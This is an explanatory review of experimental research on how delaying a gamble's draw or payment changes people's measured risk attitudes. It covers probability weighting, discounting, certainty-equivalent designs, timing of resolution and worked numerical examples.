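# Measuring risk attitudes toward delayed outcomes

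## What a risk attitude is and what delay adds

Economists and psychologists who study risk attitudes toward delayed outcomes want to know whether people treat a gamble differently when its result and payoff are months or years away. They mostly use experiments in which people choose between amounts of money.

Take one such choice. A person can have €45 for certain, or a 50% chance of €100 and otherwise nothing, and either option pays today. Suppose she takes the €45. Now move both options a year into the future: €45 for certain in twelve months, or a 50% chance of €100 in twelve months. If she picks the gamble this time, her answers differ, and impatience does not easily explain why. She may well like any payment less for having to wait for it, but both options have moved by the same year. Either her treatment of the risk itself depends on the date, or something else about a distant payment,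 such as doubt that it will ever arrive, has entered the choice. Experimenters have usually found people more risk tolerant when the gamble is delayed, among them Abdellaoui, Diecidue and Öncüler (2011), in *Risk Preferences at Different Time Periods*, and Kemel and Paraschiv (2023), in *Risking the future?*

Many decisions outside the laboratory involve outcomes that are both uncertain and delayed. A patient weighs a treatment that may or may not help in ten years, and a firm pays for research that may yield nothing years later. Nikolov (2020), in *Do Time Delay and Investment Decisions*, studied in Tanzania how a delay before an investment plan is carried out affects risk taking. Epper and Fehr-Duda (2019), in *Risk in Time*, point to insurance. Few people buy ordinary life insurance, yet many air passengers have paid exorbitant premiums for a policy covering a single flight. Both policies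 pay on death, but the flight passenger learns the outcome within hours. Epper and Fehr-Duda also suggest that a milder dislike of remote risks may be one reason governments struggle to win public support for climate policy. These applications are conjectures based on the laboratory pattern, and other explanations, such as the salience of a plane crash, could account for the same behavior.

### Lotteries, certainty equivalents and utility

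In this literature, a lottery is any option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities. The 50% chance of €100 is a lottery with an average payoff of €50. A person's certainty equivalent is the sure amount she finds as good as the lottery. If it is €41, she would give up €9 of average payoff to avoid the risk, and economists call her risk averse. Someone with a certainty equivalent of €50 is risk neutral, and someone who would turn down €55 to keep the lottery is risk seeking.

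A risk attitude is therefore a matter of degree. A person whose certainty equivalent rises from €41 to €46 has become more risk tolerant, although she is still risk averse. Most findings about delay concern changes of this size, so "more risk tolerant" usually means less risk averse rather than risk seeking.

Expected utility theory is the standard explanation for certainty equivalents below the average payoff. It assumes that a utility function, u, converts amounts of money into subjective value, and that a person values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its utilities. The 50% chance of €100 then has a value of 0.5 × u(100) + 0.5 × u(0). A person is risk averse when u is concave, meaning that each additional euro adds less value than the one before.

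Suppose, for example, that u(x) = ln(1 + x/100), a concave curve that suits someone who has €100 before any prize. The utility of €100 is then 0.69 and the utility of nothing is 0, so the lottery's expected utility is 0.35. The sure amount with that utility is about €41. *Random Discounted Expected Utility* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Gutiérrez-Daza, 2023) uses a family of such curves, ordered by a single number r. At r = 0 the curve is a straight line and the person is risk neutral. A positive r means risk aversion, and a negative r means risk seeking.

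### Weighting the chances

Expected utility theory attributes a person's risk attitude entirely to how she values money and assumes that she weights each outcome by its probability. An experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, described by Epper and Fehr-Duda, shows a problem with this assumption. Most participants preferred $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Under expected utility, that change cannot reverse a preference, so no utility function fits both majority choices. The drop from certainty to 80% evidently matters more to people than the drop from 25% to 20%.

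Rank-dependent utility keeps the utility function and adds a second curve, the probability weighting function w, which turns a stated probability into the weight it gets in the decision. For a lottery that pays x with probability p and a smaller gain y otherwise, its value is

V = w(p)u(x) + (1 − w(p))u(y).

The model is called "rank-dependent" because the better outcome gets the weight w(p) and the worse outcome gets the rest, 1 − w(p). The formula can also be written as V = u(y) + w(p)[u(x) − u(y)]. The person is sure of getting at least y, so she counts its full utility and adds the extra utility of x, multiplied by the weight on her chance of getting it. Certainty has weight 1 and impossibility has weight 0. If w(p) = p at every probability in between, the formula reduces to expected utility.

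Measured weighting curves typically have an inverse-S shape. They rise steeply near zero, flatten in the middle and rise steeply again near one. In *The Probability Weighting Function*, Prelec (1998) describes the typical curve as lying above the diagonal for small probabilities, crossing it at about one third and lying below it for larger ones. He derived a formula for it from assumptions about choice, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.65, a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.18, a 50% chance 0.45 and a 90% chance 0.79.

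Suppose that someone with this curve has linear utility for money, so that only the curve affects her risk attitude. Her certainty equivalent is €18 for a 10% chance of €100, above the average payoff of €10, and €79 for a 90% chance, below the average of €90. She seeks risk when the chance of winning is small and avoids it when the chance is large. Because her risk aversion depends on the probability, a study that uses only 50% chances can miss much of how delay affects risk attitudes at other probabilities.

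Two properties of the curve recur throughout the research on delay. Elevation is how high the curve lies; for gains, a higher curve means more optimism about winning. Sensitivity is how strongly the weight responds as the probability moves between impossible and certain. A person with low sensitivity lumps the intermediate chances together as "maybe", and her curve is nearly flat across the middle. Pan, Webb and Zank (2019), in *Delayed probabilistic risk attitude*, use a weighting function that gives each property its own parameter. The elevation parameter η is the probability at which the curve crosses the diagonal, and the sensitivity parameter σ governs how far it bends away on either side:

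w(p) = η^(1−σ) · p^σ for p up to η, and

w(p) = 1 − (1 − η)^(1−σ) · (1 − p)^σ for p above η.

At σ = 1 the weights equal the probabilities. As σ falls to 0, all intermediate probabilities end up with the same weight. Working the formula through for a few values separates the two effects:

| Weighting curve | Weight on 10% | Weight on 50% | Weight on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (σ = 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
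| Starting curve (η = 1/3, σ = 0.5) | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| More sensitive (η = 1/3, σ = 0.8) | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| More elevated (η = 1/2, σ = 0.5) | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

More elevation raises every weight and makes people keener on all lotteries. More sensitivity makes them keener on a 90% chance and less keen on a 10% chance. An experimenter who finds that delay makes people more willing to gamble at good odds therefore has to offer long shots too, to learn whether elevation or sensitivity has changed.

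Experimenters also have to separate utility from probability weighting. With Prelec's curve at α = 0.65 and the concave utility function from the earlier example, the certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of €100 is €37. The utility function alone would have given €41 and the weighting curve alone €45. Experimenters can't work out from the €37 alone how much each contributed, so they need answers to several lotteries with different amounts and chances.

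### Discounting and the benchmark

Discounting means valuing a payoff less because it comes later. Models usually represent this with a discount factor, a number that multiplies the utility of a payoff and shrinks as the delay grows. If the factor for one year is 0.8, the utility of a payment due in a year counts for 80% of what it would today.

The discount factor applies to utility, not to money. Apesteguia and colleagues give the example of two people who choose between $71.50 now and $80 one period later. The first has a discount factor of 0.91 and a strongly concave utility function, and the second has a factor of 0.90 and a linear one. The second waits, because 0.90 × $80 is $72, which is more than $71.50. The first discounts the future slightly less but takes the money now, because with her concave utility function the additional $8.50 adds little utility. Judging patience from these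 two choices alone would wrongly suggest that the second person is more patient.

Discounted expected utility joins the two theories, and Apesteguia and colleagues call it the most commonly used model of risk and time preferences. The value today of a lottery that pays x with probability p, and y otherwise, at a date t is

D(t) × [p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y)],

where D(t) is the discount factor for that date. Compare two lotteries that both pay at t. The same D(t) multiplies each of them, so it cancels, and whichever has the higher expected utility wins at every date. Delay alone should not change the ranking of two lotteries that pay on the same day.

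In the running example, a discount factor of 0.8 lowers the value of the lottery from 0.35 to 0.28. It lowers the value of a sure €41 due on the same day by the same proportion, so the same-date certainty equivalent, the sure amount paid on the day the lottery pays, stays at €41. The present certainty equivalent, a sure amount paid now, drops to about €32, but only because of the wait. An experimenter who compared €41 for the immediate lottery with €32 for the delayed one and concluded that delay makes people more cautious would be mistaking impatience for caution.

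The prediction holds for any shape of discounting, including one in which people are especially impatient about the near future, because any positive D(t) cancels. Under expected utility, it also holds if the payment might never arrive, provided that this risk is the same for both options, because the risk then scales both values by the same factor. It extends to rank-dependent utility as long as u and w are the same at every date, because D(t) then multiplies V in the same way.

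Apesteguia and colleagues assume that baseline wealth stays constant over time and that people consume a prize when they receive it. If baseline wealth changes, choices about immediate and delayed prizes can differ without any special effect of delay. With the logarithmic curve, someone who has €100 today values the 50% chance of €100 at €41 and takes the sure €45. If she expects to have €300 next year, she values the same lottery paid then at about €46 and chooses the gamble. A student about to start a first job might answer this way. The weight of this objection depends on whether people consider their future finances when choosing between such small sums.

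Choices between payments on different dates can also depend on the order in which a person combines risk and time. She might value each date's lottery and then discount, or value each possible stream of payments and then weigh the chances of the streams. The order does not matter under expected utility but can change the answer under rank-dependent utility, as Andreoni, Feldman and Sprenger (2017) explain in *A Stream of Prospects or a Prospect of Streams*. Their experiment with 144 undergraduates gave more support to valuing each date's lottery first. Both orders give the same value when a single lottery pays on a single date, which is one more reason to compare options that share a payment date.

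Discounted expected utility also makes predictions about choices across dates, and these have done poorly in tests. It predicts that halving the probabilities of both a sooner and a later payment will not change how a person splits a budget between them, because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, compared budgets in which both payments were certain with budgets in which each had an independent 50% chance, and 85% of their 80 participants departed from the prediction. When neither payment was certain, participants' choices came close to the model's predictions.

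The simplest way to test the same-date prediction separately is to offer one pair of options at several dates. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment by Manel Baucells and Franz Heukamp in which participants chose between €9 for sure and an 80% chance of €12, both paid on the same day. The share who took the sure €9 was 58% when the options paid immediately, 55% when they paid in a month and 43% when they paid in three months. Discounted expected utility with constant baseline wealth predicts the same share at every date, apart from noise in people's answers.

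## Setting the dates of the choice, the draw and the payment

An experimenter who postpones a lottery must set several dates. The draw, which determines whether the participant wins, can take place on the day she makes her choice or later, and the money can arrive on the day of the draw or later. The sure amount she compares with the lottery also has a payment date, which can differ from the lottery's.

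Noussair and Wu (2006), in *Risk aversion in the present and the future*, had undergraduates at Emory University choose between a safer and a riskier lottery that paid on the same day. In the main version of the experiment, participants chose once for lotteries played at the end of the session and once for lotteries played three months later. For the later lotteries, they had to return to roll the die and collect their cash, so both the draw and the payment were delayed. Somasundaram and Eli (2022), in *Risk and time preferences interaction*, worked with 50 students in Paris and delayed only the payment. They held the draw at the end of the session and paid a day later, or two or four months after that.

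When an experiment delays the draw and the payment together, a change in people's choices could come from waiting longer for the money or from waiting longer to learn the outcome. An early draw removes this ambiguity but makes the experiment less like many real risks, since patients and investors usually have to wait to learn the outcome too. Öncüler, Abdellaoui and colleagues (2022) studied the draw date by itself in *Temporal Risk* by fixing the payment date and offering lotteries with an early or a late draw. Kemel and Paraschiv designed their experiment to control for both the timing of the draw and discounting.

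### When the sure amount pays

The payment date of the sure amount determines whether discounting affects the measured risk attitude. Take a lottery that pays x with probability p at date t, and otherwise nothing. Let C be the sure amount, paid at date s, that the participant finds exactly as good. With the discount factor D, the utility function u and the weighting function w, her indifference means that

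D(s) × u(C) = D(t) × w(p) × u(x),

and therefore

u(C) = [D(t)/D(s)] × w(p) × u(x).

If the certainty equivalent C is paid on the same date as the risky outcome, s equals t and discounting cancels. If C is paid immediately, D(s) is 1 and D(t) stays in the equation, so C reflects the person's impatience as well as her attitude to risk.

Suppose that a participant has linear utility, gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.45 and has a discount factor of 0.8 for a year. Her certainty equivalent for a 50% chance of €100 depends on the two payment dates:

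| Lottery pays | Sure amount pays | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Today | €45 |
| In a year | In a year | €45 |
| In a year | Today | €36 |
| Today | In a year | €56.25 |

Her attitude to risk is the same in all four rows. The €36 is €14 below the average payoff, but only €5 of that is due to risk, and the other €9 is due to the delay. The error is in the opposite direction in the last row, where she has to wait for the sure amount instead, so she asks for more than the average payoff and looks risk seeking.

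An experimenter can try to remove the discounting afterward. If the participant also reports that €80 today is as good as a sure €100 in a year, her discount factor is 0.8, and dividing €36 by it recovers the €45. But any error in the discount factor then distorts the estimate of her risk attitude. With an estimate of 0.9 the corrected figure is €40, which makes her look more risk averse than she is, and with 0.7 it is €51, which makes her look slightly risk seeking.

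Curved utility complicates the conversion because discounting applies to utility, not to money. If the same person's utility were the square root of the amount, her same-date certainty equivalent would be €20.25 and her present certainty equivalent €12.96, which is 64% as much, although her discount factor is still 0.8. She would also accept €64 today in place of a sure €100 in a year, so the choice between sure payments still gives the right conversion rate, 0.64. This works for any utility function that is a power of the amount, but not for every curved utility function.

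The correction also assumes that the order of the steps does not matter. In the linear example, the participant could first replace next year's lottery with a sure €45 next year and then discount that to €36. She could also replace it with a 50% chance of €80 today, which is also worth €36 to her. In the three experiments in *How Do We Evaluate Future Gambles?* (Öncüler and Onay, 2009), however, the value people gave a future gamble depended on the steps used to reach it. Öncüler and Onay propose that people adjust for the delay first and then for the risk. *Path Dependency in the Discounting of Delayed and Probabilistic Gains and Losses* compares both step-by-step valuations with a single direct valuation of the delayed lottery. A present certainty equivalent can therefore depend on how the experimenter asks for it.

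Present certainty equivalents remain useful because many real decisions are between a sure outcome now and a risky one later. Idzikowska, Tyszka and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Delay on Risk Tolerance and Probability Weights*, mention a plaintiff who can accept a settlement now or wait for a larger but uncertain court award. Their example of a same-date comparison is a diner choosing between a restaurant that is always mediocre and one that is either delicious or terrible, for a dinner three months away. The plaintiff's choice depends on patience as well as risk, so a researcher needs to know about both to predict it.

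### The same lotteries with both kinds of certainty equivalent

Idzikowska and colleagues ran one experiment with each design at the Warsaw University of Life Sciences. Both experiments used the same lotteries, which paid either 3,000 Polish złoty (PLN), about $800, or nothing, with a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% chance of winning. The draw took place now, in three months or in twelve months, and winners received the money immediately after it. One randomly chosen participant would receive real money based on one of their decisions.

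The instructions asked students to imagine holding a ticket for a university lottery that they could exchange for a voucher. In the first experiment, the voucher paid on the day of the draw, so the answers were same-date certainty equivalents. In the second, it paid immediately, which made the answers for delayed lotteries present certainty equivalents. A computer offered 1,500 PLN for the ticket at first. It then offered 2,250 PLN to students who had kept the lottery and 750 PLN to those who had taken the money, and it continued in this way for eight rounds before calculating the point of indifference. After excluding students who gave more than three inconsistent answers, the researchers analyzed 52 of 57 participants in the first experiment and 48 of 56 in the second. The median certainty equivalents, in PLN, were:

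| Chance of 3,000 PLN | Same-date: now | 3 months | 12 months | Present: now | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 117 | 170 | 246 | 175 | 99 | 99 |
| 25% | 451 | 474 | 380 | 369 | 187 | 205 |
| 50% | 750 | 1,060 | 1,201 | 796 | 744 | 615 |
| 75% | 1,406 | 1,494 | 1,570 | 1,166 | 1,253 | 1,230 |
| 95% | 2,080 | 2,261 | 2,385 | 2,250 | 2,630 | 2,361 |

With same-date certainty equivalents, students valued the delayed lotteries more highly at four of the five probabilities. With a twelve-month delay, the value of a 50% chance rose from 750 to 1,201 PLN, still below its average payoff of 1,500. The value of a 5% chance rose from 117 to 246 PLN, above its average payoff of 150, so the typical student went from avoiding that risk to seeking it. The value of a 25% chance fell at twelve months.

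The evidence for the pattern is modest. The difference between delays was statistically significant for the 5% chance (p = 0.005), narrowly missed significance for the 50% chance (p = 0.051) and was not significant at the other three probabilities. The researchers also checked, for each student, ten pairs of answers that differed only in the delay. On average, 6.5 of the ten rose with the delay, while random answers would give about five. The two "now" columns also suggest that the answers are noisy. Both groups valued an immediate lottery against immediate money, but their medians for the 75% chance differ by 240 PLN, more than the effect of a year's delay on that lottery in the first experiment. Comparing each student's own answers across delays removes only some of this noise.

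Measured by present certainty equivalents, a year's delay lowered the value of the three lotteries with chances of 50% or less and slightly raised that of the other two. These figures include discounting, so the researchers also asked the second group how much money today was worth as much as a sure 3,000 PLN in three or twelve months. They summarized the medians with a hyperbolic formula, in which an amount A due after t months is worth A/(1 + kt) today, and estimated k at 0.012. At that rate, 3,000 PLN in a year is worth about 2,620 PLN now.

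They then fitted a curve to the five medians at each delay, using the utility function u(x) = x^θ and Prelec's probability weighting function. A higher θ means more risk tolerance, and the parameter of Prelec's function measures sensitivity to probability.

| Estimate | Now | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-date: utility exponent θ | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Same-date: sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
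| Present: utility exponent θ | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Present: sensitivity | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Delay raised θ in the first experiment and lowered it in the second. Idzikowska and colleagues concluded that people are more risk tolerant when they compare a delayed lottery with delayed money, and less so when they compare it with money now. In both experiments, the weighting curve was closer to a straight line for lotteries delayed by twelve months than for immediate ones.

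Their conclusion about the second experiment fits only some of the lotteries. Multiplying the twelve-month medians by 1.144 removes the discounting they estimated. The 5% chance is then worth 113 PLN, against 175 for the immediate lottery, and the 50% chance 704 PLN, against 796. But the 75% chance is worth 1,407 PLN, against 1,166, and the 95% chance 2,701, against 2,250. The students were more cautious about delayed lotteries with low chances of winning and less cautious about those with high chances. A higher discount rate would not remove this contrast. Bringing the 5% chance back up to 175 PLN would take a multiplier of about 1.77, which would raise the 95% chance of 3,000 PLN to almost 4,200 PLN. Somasundaram and Eli found the opposite pattern in their present certainty equivalents, where delay mattered little for small chances and more for large ones.

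The estimates of θ are also hard to interpret, because every lottery had the same prize. Under the fitted model, the same-date certainty equivalent is

C = x × exp(−(1/θ) × (−ln p)^α),

where α is the sensitivity parameter. Prelec's weighting function also has a two-parameter version, which Somasundaram and Eli use, with a multiplier in exactly the place where 1/θ stands here. That multiplier lowers the whole weighting curve as it grows, so it measures pessimism. The rise in θ from 0.66 to 0.77 reduces 1/θ from 1.52 to 1.30. A person whose utility stayed the same but who became more optimistic about winning would give the same answers. Idzikowska and colleagues acknowledge that their first experiment cannot settle which of the two functions is responsible for the change in risk attitude. They also fitted the model only to medians, because five lotteries per delay gave very noisy estimates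 for individuals, and so they could not test whether the parameters differed significantly between delays.

Idzikowska and colleagues report similar evidence from an unpublished study by Rolison and colleagues, which used four combinations of dates. People again seemed less risk tolerant when they compared a delayed lottery with immediate money, but the study did not find the usual increase in risk tolerance when both options were delayed. Participants who compared an immediate lottery with delayed money seemed to seek risk, but discounting alone would produce that result, as in the last row of the €100 example. Idzikowska and colleagues suggest that people may dislike the combination of delay and risk, in addition to disliking each separately. Their own data cannot distinguish this from an error in the discount rate, because they applied one rate, estimated from choices between sure payments,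 to all five lotteries.

### Making a late payment as good as an early one

In most experiments with real money, researchers have to persuade participants that a payment months away will arrive and will be no more trouble to collect than money today. Participants who doubt that it will arrive may choose the earlier money for a reason that has little to do with patience or attitudes toward risk. Paying both options on the same date helps, because the doubt then applies to both. If people weight probabilities nonlinearly, though, the risk of non-payment may not cancel out and can still affect their choices.

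The cost of collecting a payment may not cancel out between the options either. Suppose that the participant with linear utility and a weight of 0.45 would pay €5 to avoid a trip to the laboratory. If both options pay at the session, her certainty equivalent is €45. If both pay in a year but the draw is held at the session, she has to make the trip for a sure amount, but for the lottery only if she wins. She is then indifferent when C − 5 = 0.45 × (100 − 5), which gives a C of €47.75. She appears more risk tolerant when payment is delayed, but only because of the trip. If she has to come back for the draw itself, as Noussair and Wu's participants did, she makes the trip for either option and C returns to €45. A present certainty equivalent creates the opposite bias, because she receives the sure amount at the session without another trip, while the lottery's value today falls from €36 to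 0.8 × 0.45 × 95 = €34.20.

A common remedy is a front-end delay, in which even the earliest payment comes after the session. Somasundaram and Eli paid the earliest amounts the day after the session and required everyone to return to the laboratory for their money, whatever the payment date. They showed participants the cash for a future payment, put it in an envelope that stayed at the laboratory and gave them a receipt for claiming it. In the example, requiring a trip tomorrow for the early lottery would raise its certainty equivalent to €47.75 as well, the same as that of the late lottery.

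Andreoni and Sprenger spared participants a trip to collect their money by sending every payment through the campus mail. They recruited only students who lived on campus, because each of them had a locked mailbox. The sooner payment came a week after the session and the later one four or eight weeks after that, on the same day of the week. They chose dates outside holidays, school vacations and final examinations. Every participant received $5 on each of the two dates in addition to any winnings, so moving all the winnings to one date did not save anyone the effort of dealing with a second payment.

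Several further steps were meant to make the payments believable. Students addressed the envelopes to themselves and wrote the amounts and dates inside the flaps. The payments were personal checks from Andreoni, because 249 students surveyed beforehand had given such checks a higher average cash value than Amazon gift cards, PayPal transfers or the university's own payment system. Participants also got Andreoni's business card, with a promise that he would have any missing payment delivered by hand. In an accompanying survey, all 80 participants said they expected to receive their money.

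Experimenters without a campus mail service have used simpler arrangements. *Questionnaire and Instructions of the Experiments* (2020) told participants at the Wharton Behavioral Lab that they could collect delayed payments in cash during office hours from the due date onward. They would get an email reminder as the date approached, every due date fell on a day when the school was open, and a named professor was responsible for the payment. Some questions offered money "today", paid at the end of the session, so a person who chose $10 today over a larger amount in two weeks might have been avoiding a second visit. Other questions compared payments in one week with payments in two, three or four weeks, so both options required a second visit.

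Noussair and Wu scheduled all future payments within the same academic year, so that students had little reason to think they would have left before the money was due. Participants could still collect immediate winnings at the session, whereas delayed winnings required another visit. Noussair and Wu therefore added a treatment in which the earlier lottery paid the next day and the later one two months after that. If the difference between present and future lotteries had arisen because participants doubted they would be paid later, it should have shrunk or disappeared when both payments were delayed. Participants still took more risk in the later lottery, but only 19 people took part in that comparison and the difference fell just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.063).

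A front-end delay has its own drawback. If people behave differently only when they can get money today, a study whose earliest payment comes a week later will not detect it. Mobile payments can avoid this problem because an experimenter can send money at once or months later without asking anyone to travel. In *How soon is now?*, Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020) paid 494 participants in Kenya through M-Pesa, which transfers money to people's phones in real time. They could therefore include payments on the day of the session while tightly controlling the costs of collecting early and late money.

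## Whether the date of the draw matters by itself

*Risk Preferences at Different Time Periods* delayed both the draw and the payment, as Noussair and Wu did, so its results can't show which delay made people more risk tolerant. Adding a lottery drawn at the session but paid months later separates the two effects. Comparing it with a lottery drawn and paid at the session shows the effect of a later payment. Comparing it with a lottery drawn and paid months later shows the effect of a later draw, since both pay on the same day. Somasundaram and Eli made the first comparison, and Öncüler and colleagues made the second. The second is informative only if people can care about the date of a draw even when it doesn't change when they are paid.

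### Caring about when uncertainty ends

David Kreps and Evan Porteus proposed in 1978 that a person may care when uncertainty ends even if she can't act on the news. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) describes their recursive model, in which the value of her situation today depends on what she consumes today and on the average of the values she might face at the next date. With today's consumption held constant, her value today is an increasing function φ of that average.

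Take a lottery that pays x with probability p, and otherwise y, at a fixed later date. If the draw takes place on the payment date, she averages the utilities first and applies φ to the result:

φ(p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y)).

If the draw takes place today, she will know her prize at once, so φ applies to each utility and the averaging comes last:

p·φ(u(x)) + (1 − p)·φ(u(y)).

When φ is linear, the two values are equal and the model reduces to expected utility. She prefers the early draw when φ is convex, because the second value is then larger, and the late draw when φ is concave.

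Suppose that she has the logarithmic utility function from the earlier example, u(x) = ln(1 + x/100), and that φ(v) = v^1.25, which is convex. Her same-date certainty equivalents for a 50% chance of €100 are then:

| Draw | Lottery and sure amount pay | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Today | €41 |
| Today | In a year | €49 |
| In a year | In a year | €41 |

In the last row, φ applies to both the whole lottery and the sure amount, so it cancels. Kreps–Porteus preferences therefore can't explain why people become more risk tolerant when both dates move, unless u also changes. They can produce a change when only the payment moves. An experimenter who held the draw at the session and saw €41 rise to €49 might attribute the rise to the delayed payment, when in fact this person likes to learn the outcome early.

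### The practical value of early news

Early news about money can also be useful for reasons unrelated to φ. Suppose someone has €100 to spend over two periods and a 50% chance of another €100 in the second, and her utility in each period is the logarithm of what she spends. If she learns the result now, she spends €100 in each period if she has won and €50 in each if she has not. If she has to wait, her best plan is to spend about €61 now, which is too little if she wins and too much if she loses. She would give up about 5% of her spending to learn the result early, even though she is an expected utility maximizer who doesn't care about suspense.

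Experiments that pay money usually can't separate this planning value from a preference for knowing early for its own sake. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017), in *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, avoided the problem by using leisure as the reward. Their 61 participants, mostly undergraduates in Berlin, returned for two 90-minute sessions, one week and five weeks after the first visit. They split each session between watching YouTube and moving sliders on a screen, a task chosen because it was dull. A coin toss determined whether they would work for 10 or 170 of the 180 half-minute units in the last session. They could have the toss at the end of the first visit or at the start of the last session, and the choice affected how much they had to work in the middle session. From the point at which each person switched between the early and late toss, Meissner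 and Pfeiffer calculated a timing premium, the share of expected viewing time that the person would give up to know early.

The average premium was 4.5%, or a little over four minutes out of 95, and the median was zero. About 59% of participants had a premium below 2%, about 15% had one above 10%, and nobody strongly preferred the late toss. In the journal version (2022), the average is about 5%. Models of financial markets imply much larger premiums. Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) calculated that people in one influential model would give up roughly 30% of their lifetime consumption to resolve all risk early. The comparison is loose, because not knowing for five weeks how long one will have to move sliders matters much less than a lifetime of uncertain income.

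Meissner and Pfeiffer also tested the theory behind the premium. In the version of the recursive model that economists use most, a person prefers early resolution exactly when her risk aversion exceeds the inverse of her willingness to shift consumption between dates. They estimated both quantities from separate choices and used them to predict each person's premium. Some people did want to know early, but the predictions had no significant correlation with the premiums they measured, and in the journal version the correlation is negative.

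### Hope

Some people prefer to learn the outcome of a gamble later. In *Hope*, Chew and Ho (1994) call the enjoyment of delaying the resolution of uncertainty "hope". Participants who considered hypothetical scenarios showed hope most often when there was a small chance of a large gain, and it was not correlated with their risk attitudes. Dan Lovallo and Daniel Kahneman (2000) asked people how attractive various imaginary gambles were and whether they would accept a delay in the result. Golman, Gurney and Loewenstein (2020) report in *Information gaps for risk and ambiguity* that the more willing people were to accept a gamble, the more they wanted its resolution delayed. These findings are compatible because a person with any risk attitude may enjoy looking forward to the gambles she likes.

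Hypothetical questions are weak evidence about suspense because participants don't have to live through it. Martin Kocher and colleagues (2014) offered tickets for a real state lottery, and a large minority of participants strictly preferred the one with the later draw. In *Investment Resolution of Risk and the Role of Affect* (2011), Frans van Winden, Michal Krawczyk and Astrid Hopfensitz had people invest their own money and learn the result either at once or two days later. The delay could change how much people invested, depending on the risk involved, and their emotions were the only measured factor that could explain the effect.

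### Matching probabilities

These studies mostly show which draw date people prefer. To connect that preference with the utility and weighting functions, Öncüler and colleagues ran two experiments with matching probabilities. Both lotteries offer the same two prizes on the same future date, but one has its draw now and the other later. The matching probability is the chance of winning with the early draw that a person finds as good as a given chance with the late draw. If she finds a 42% chance drawn now as good as a 50% chance drawn later, she would give up eight percentage points to have the draw now. Because she doesn't compare amounts of money or payments on different dates, her answer needs no correction for discounting.

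Under Kreps–Porteus preferences, a matching probability reflects the shape of φ. The person in the table above would give exactly 42% for prizes of €100 and nothing. If the prizes were €200 and €100, she would give 49%, because the utilities then lie on a different part of φ. A second explanation leaves φ out and assumes that people weight probabilities differently when the draw is late. The matching probability q for a late chance p then solves w_now(q) = w_late(p). The prizes don't appear in this equation, so she would give the same answer for both pairs of prizes.

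The weighting explanation fit the data better and predicted choices more accurately. With a later draw, people became less sensitive to the chance of winning and more pessimistic about it. As an invented example, suppose that in the weighting function of Pan and colleagues the early curve has η = 1/3 and σ = 0.5, and the late curve is lower and flatter, with η = 1/4 and σ = 0.4. A late 90% chance is then worth an early 83%, a late 50% chance an early 39%, and a late 10% chance an early 9%. The drop in percentage points is smallest for the long shots that Chew and Ho associate with hope, because lower sensitivity raises the weight on small chances and almost makes up for the pessimism.

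In *Risk Preferences at Different Time Periods*, a study by three of the same four researchers, delaying the draw and payment together made people more optimistic about winning. If a late draw on its own makes them more pessimistic, it can't be the source of that optimism, and delaying payment alone should raise risk tolerance by more than the combined delay does. This inference is tentative because it compares different participants and procedures. Kemel and Paraschiv's experiment gives better evidence on the effect of delaying payment because it controls for the date of the draw. Some of the apparent pessimism about late draws may also be due to the usefulness of knowing one's income in advance, since the lotteries paid money, although this effect should be small for small prizes.

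### One result or several pieces of news

People may get partial information about the outcome of a delayed lottery before the final draw, and they have preferences about that too. Zarate-Pina (2021), in *Preferences over timing of uncertainty under risk and ambiguity*, asked students to choose between lotteries with the same overall chance of winning, some settled by one draw and others by two. In the two-draw lotteries, the first ball drawn from an urn of 100 determined which balls went into the second urn. Suppose that numbers 31 to 80 win and the dividing line is 50. If the first ball is 50 or lower, the second urn holds balls 1 to 50 and the chance of winning falls from 50% to 40%. Otherwise it holds balls 51 to 100 and the chance rises to 60%.

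When the students knew the probabilities, a majority strictly preferred not to get the result in stages, whether the overall chance of winning was 10%, 50% or 90%. The students also expressed strict preferences between one draw and two more often than between an early and a late draw. In an experiment by Florian Zimmermann (2015), which Zarate-Pina reviews, however, about half of the participants preferred to get their information all at once and half gradually over a week.

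Zarate-Pina also describes a finding by Kirby Nielsen (2020) that affects how an experimenter should word the instructions. People preferred to learn early about an outcome that had already been determined, but preferred late resolution when the outcome was yet to be determined. A participant may therefore feel differently about waiting to open a sealed envelope than about waiting for a die to be rolled, even if she knows equally little about both outcomes.

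### When the money is someone else's

In *Risk taking on behalf of others*, Cappelen, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) varied when participants learned the result of a lottery, using a much larger sample from a panel of Norway's general population. The 2,019 participants chose between lotteries and sure amounts for another person, whom the researchers recruited and paid later. Each participant compared four lotteries, taken from a set of ten used in *Risk Preferences at Different Time Periods*, with seven sure amounts each. One in five participants had a choice carried out. Participants learned the result at the end of the session, a week later, three months later or never. The researchers could withhold the result only because the money went to someone else.

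*Decision making on behalf of others*, Xu's doctoral thesis, contains an earlier version of the study. Recipients in every group were paid five months after the experiment began, so the time value of money could not affect the comparison. Participants chose the lottery in 44.0% of decisions when they would learn the result immediately, 44.9% when they would learn it after a week, 44.8% after three months and 43.4% when they would never learn it. The standard errors of the differences were about 1.5 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a three-month delay changing the share choosing the lottery by roughly −2 to +4 points. In the experiment by Baucells and Heukamp, where people chose for themselves and both the draw and the payment were delayed, that share rose by 15 points over three months.

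The 2019 pre-analysis plan predicted more risk taking with the long delay, mainly through probability weighting. The thesis version reported that the median participant became more risk seeking with long delays, but that differences among participants offset this effect. The 2025 version finds no difference in the decision process either, so it gives the prediction little support.

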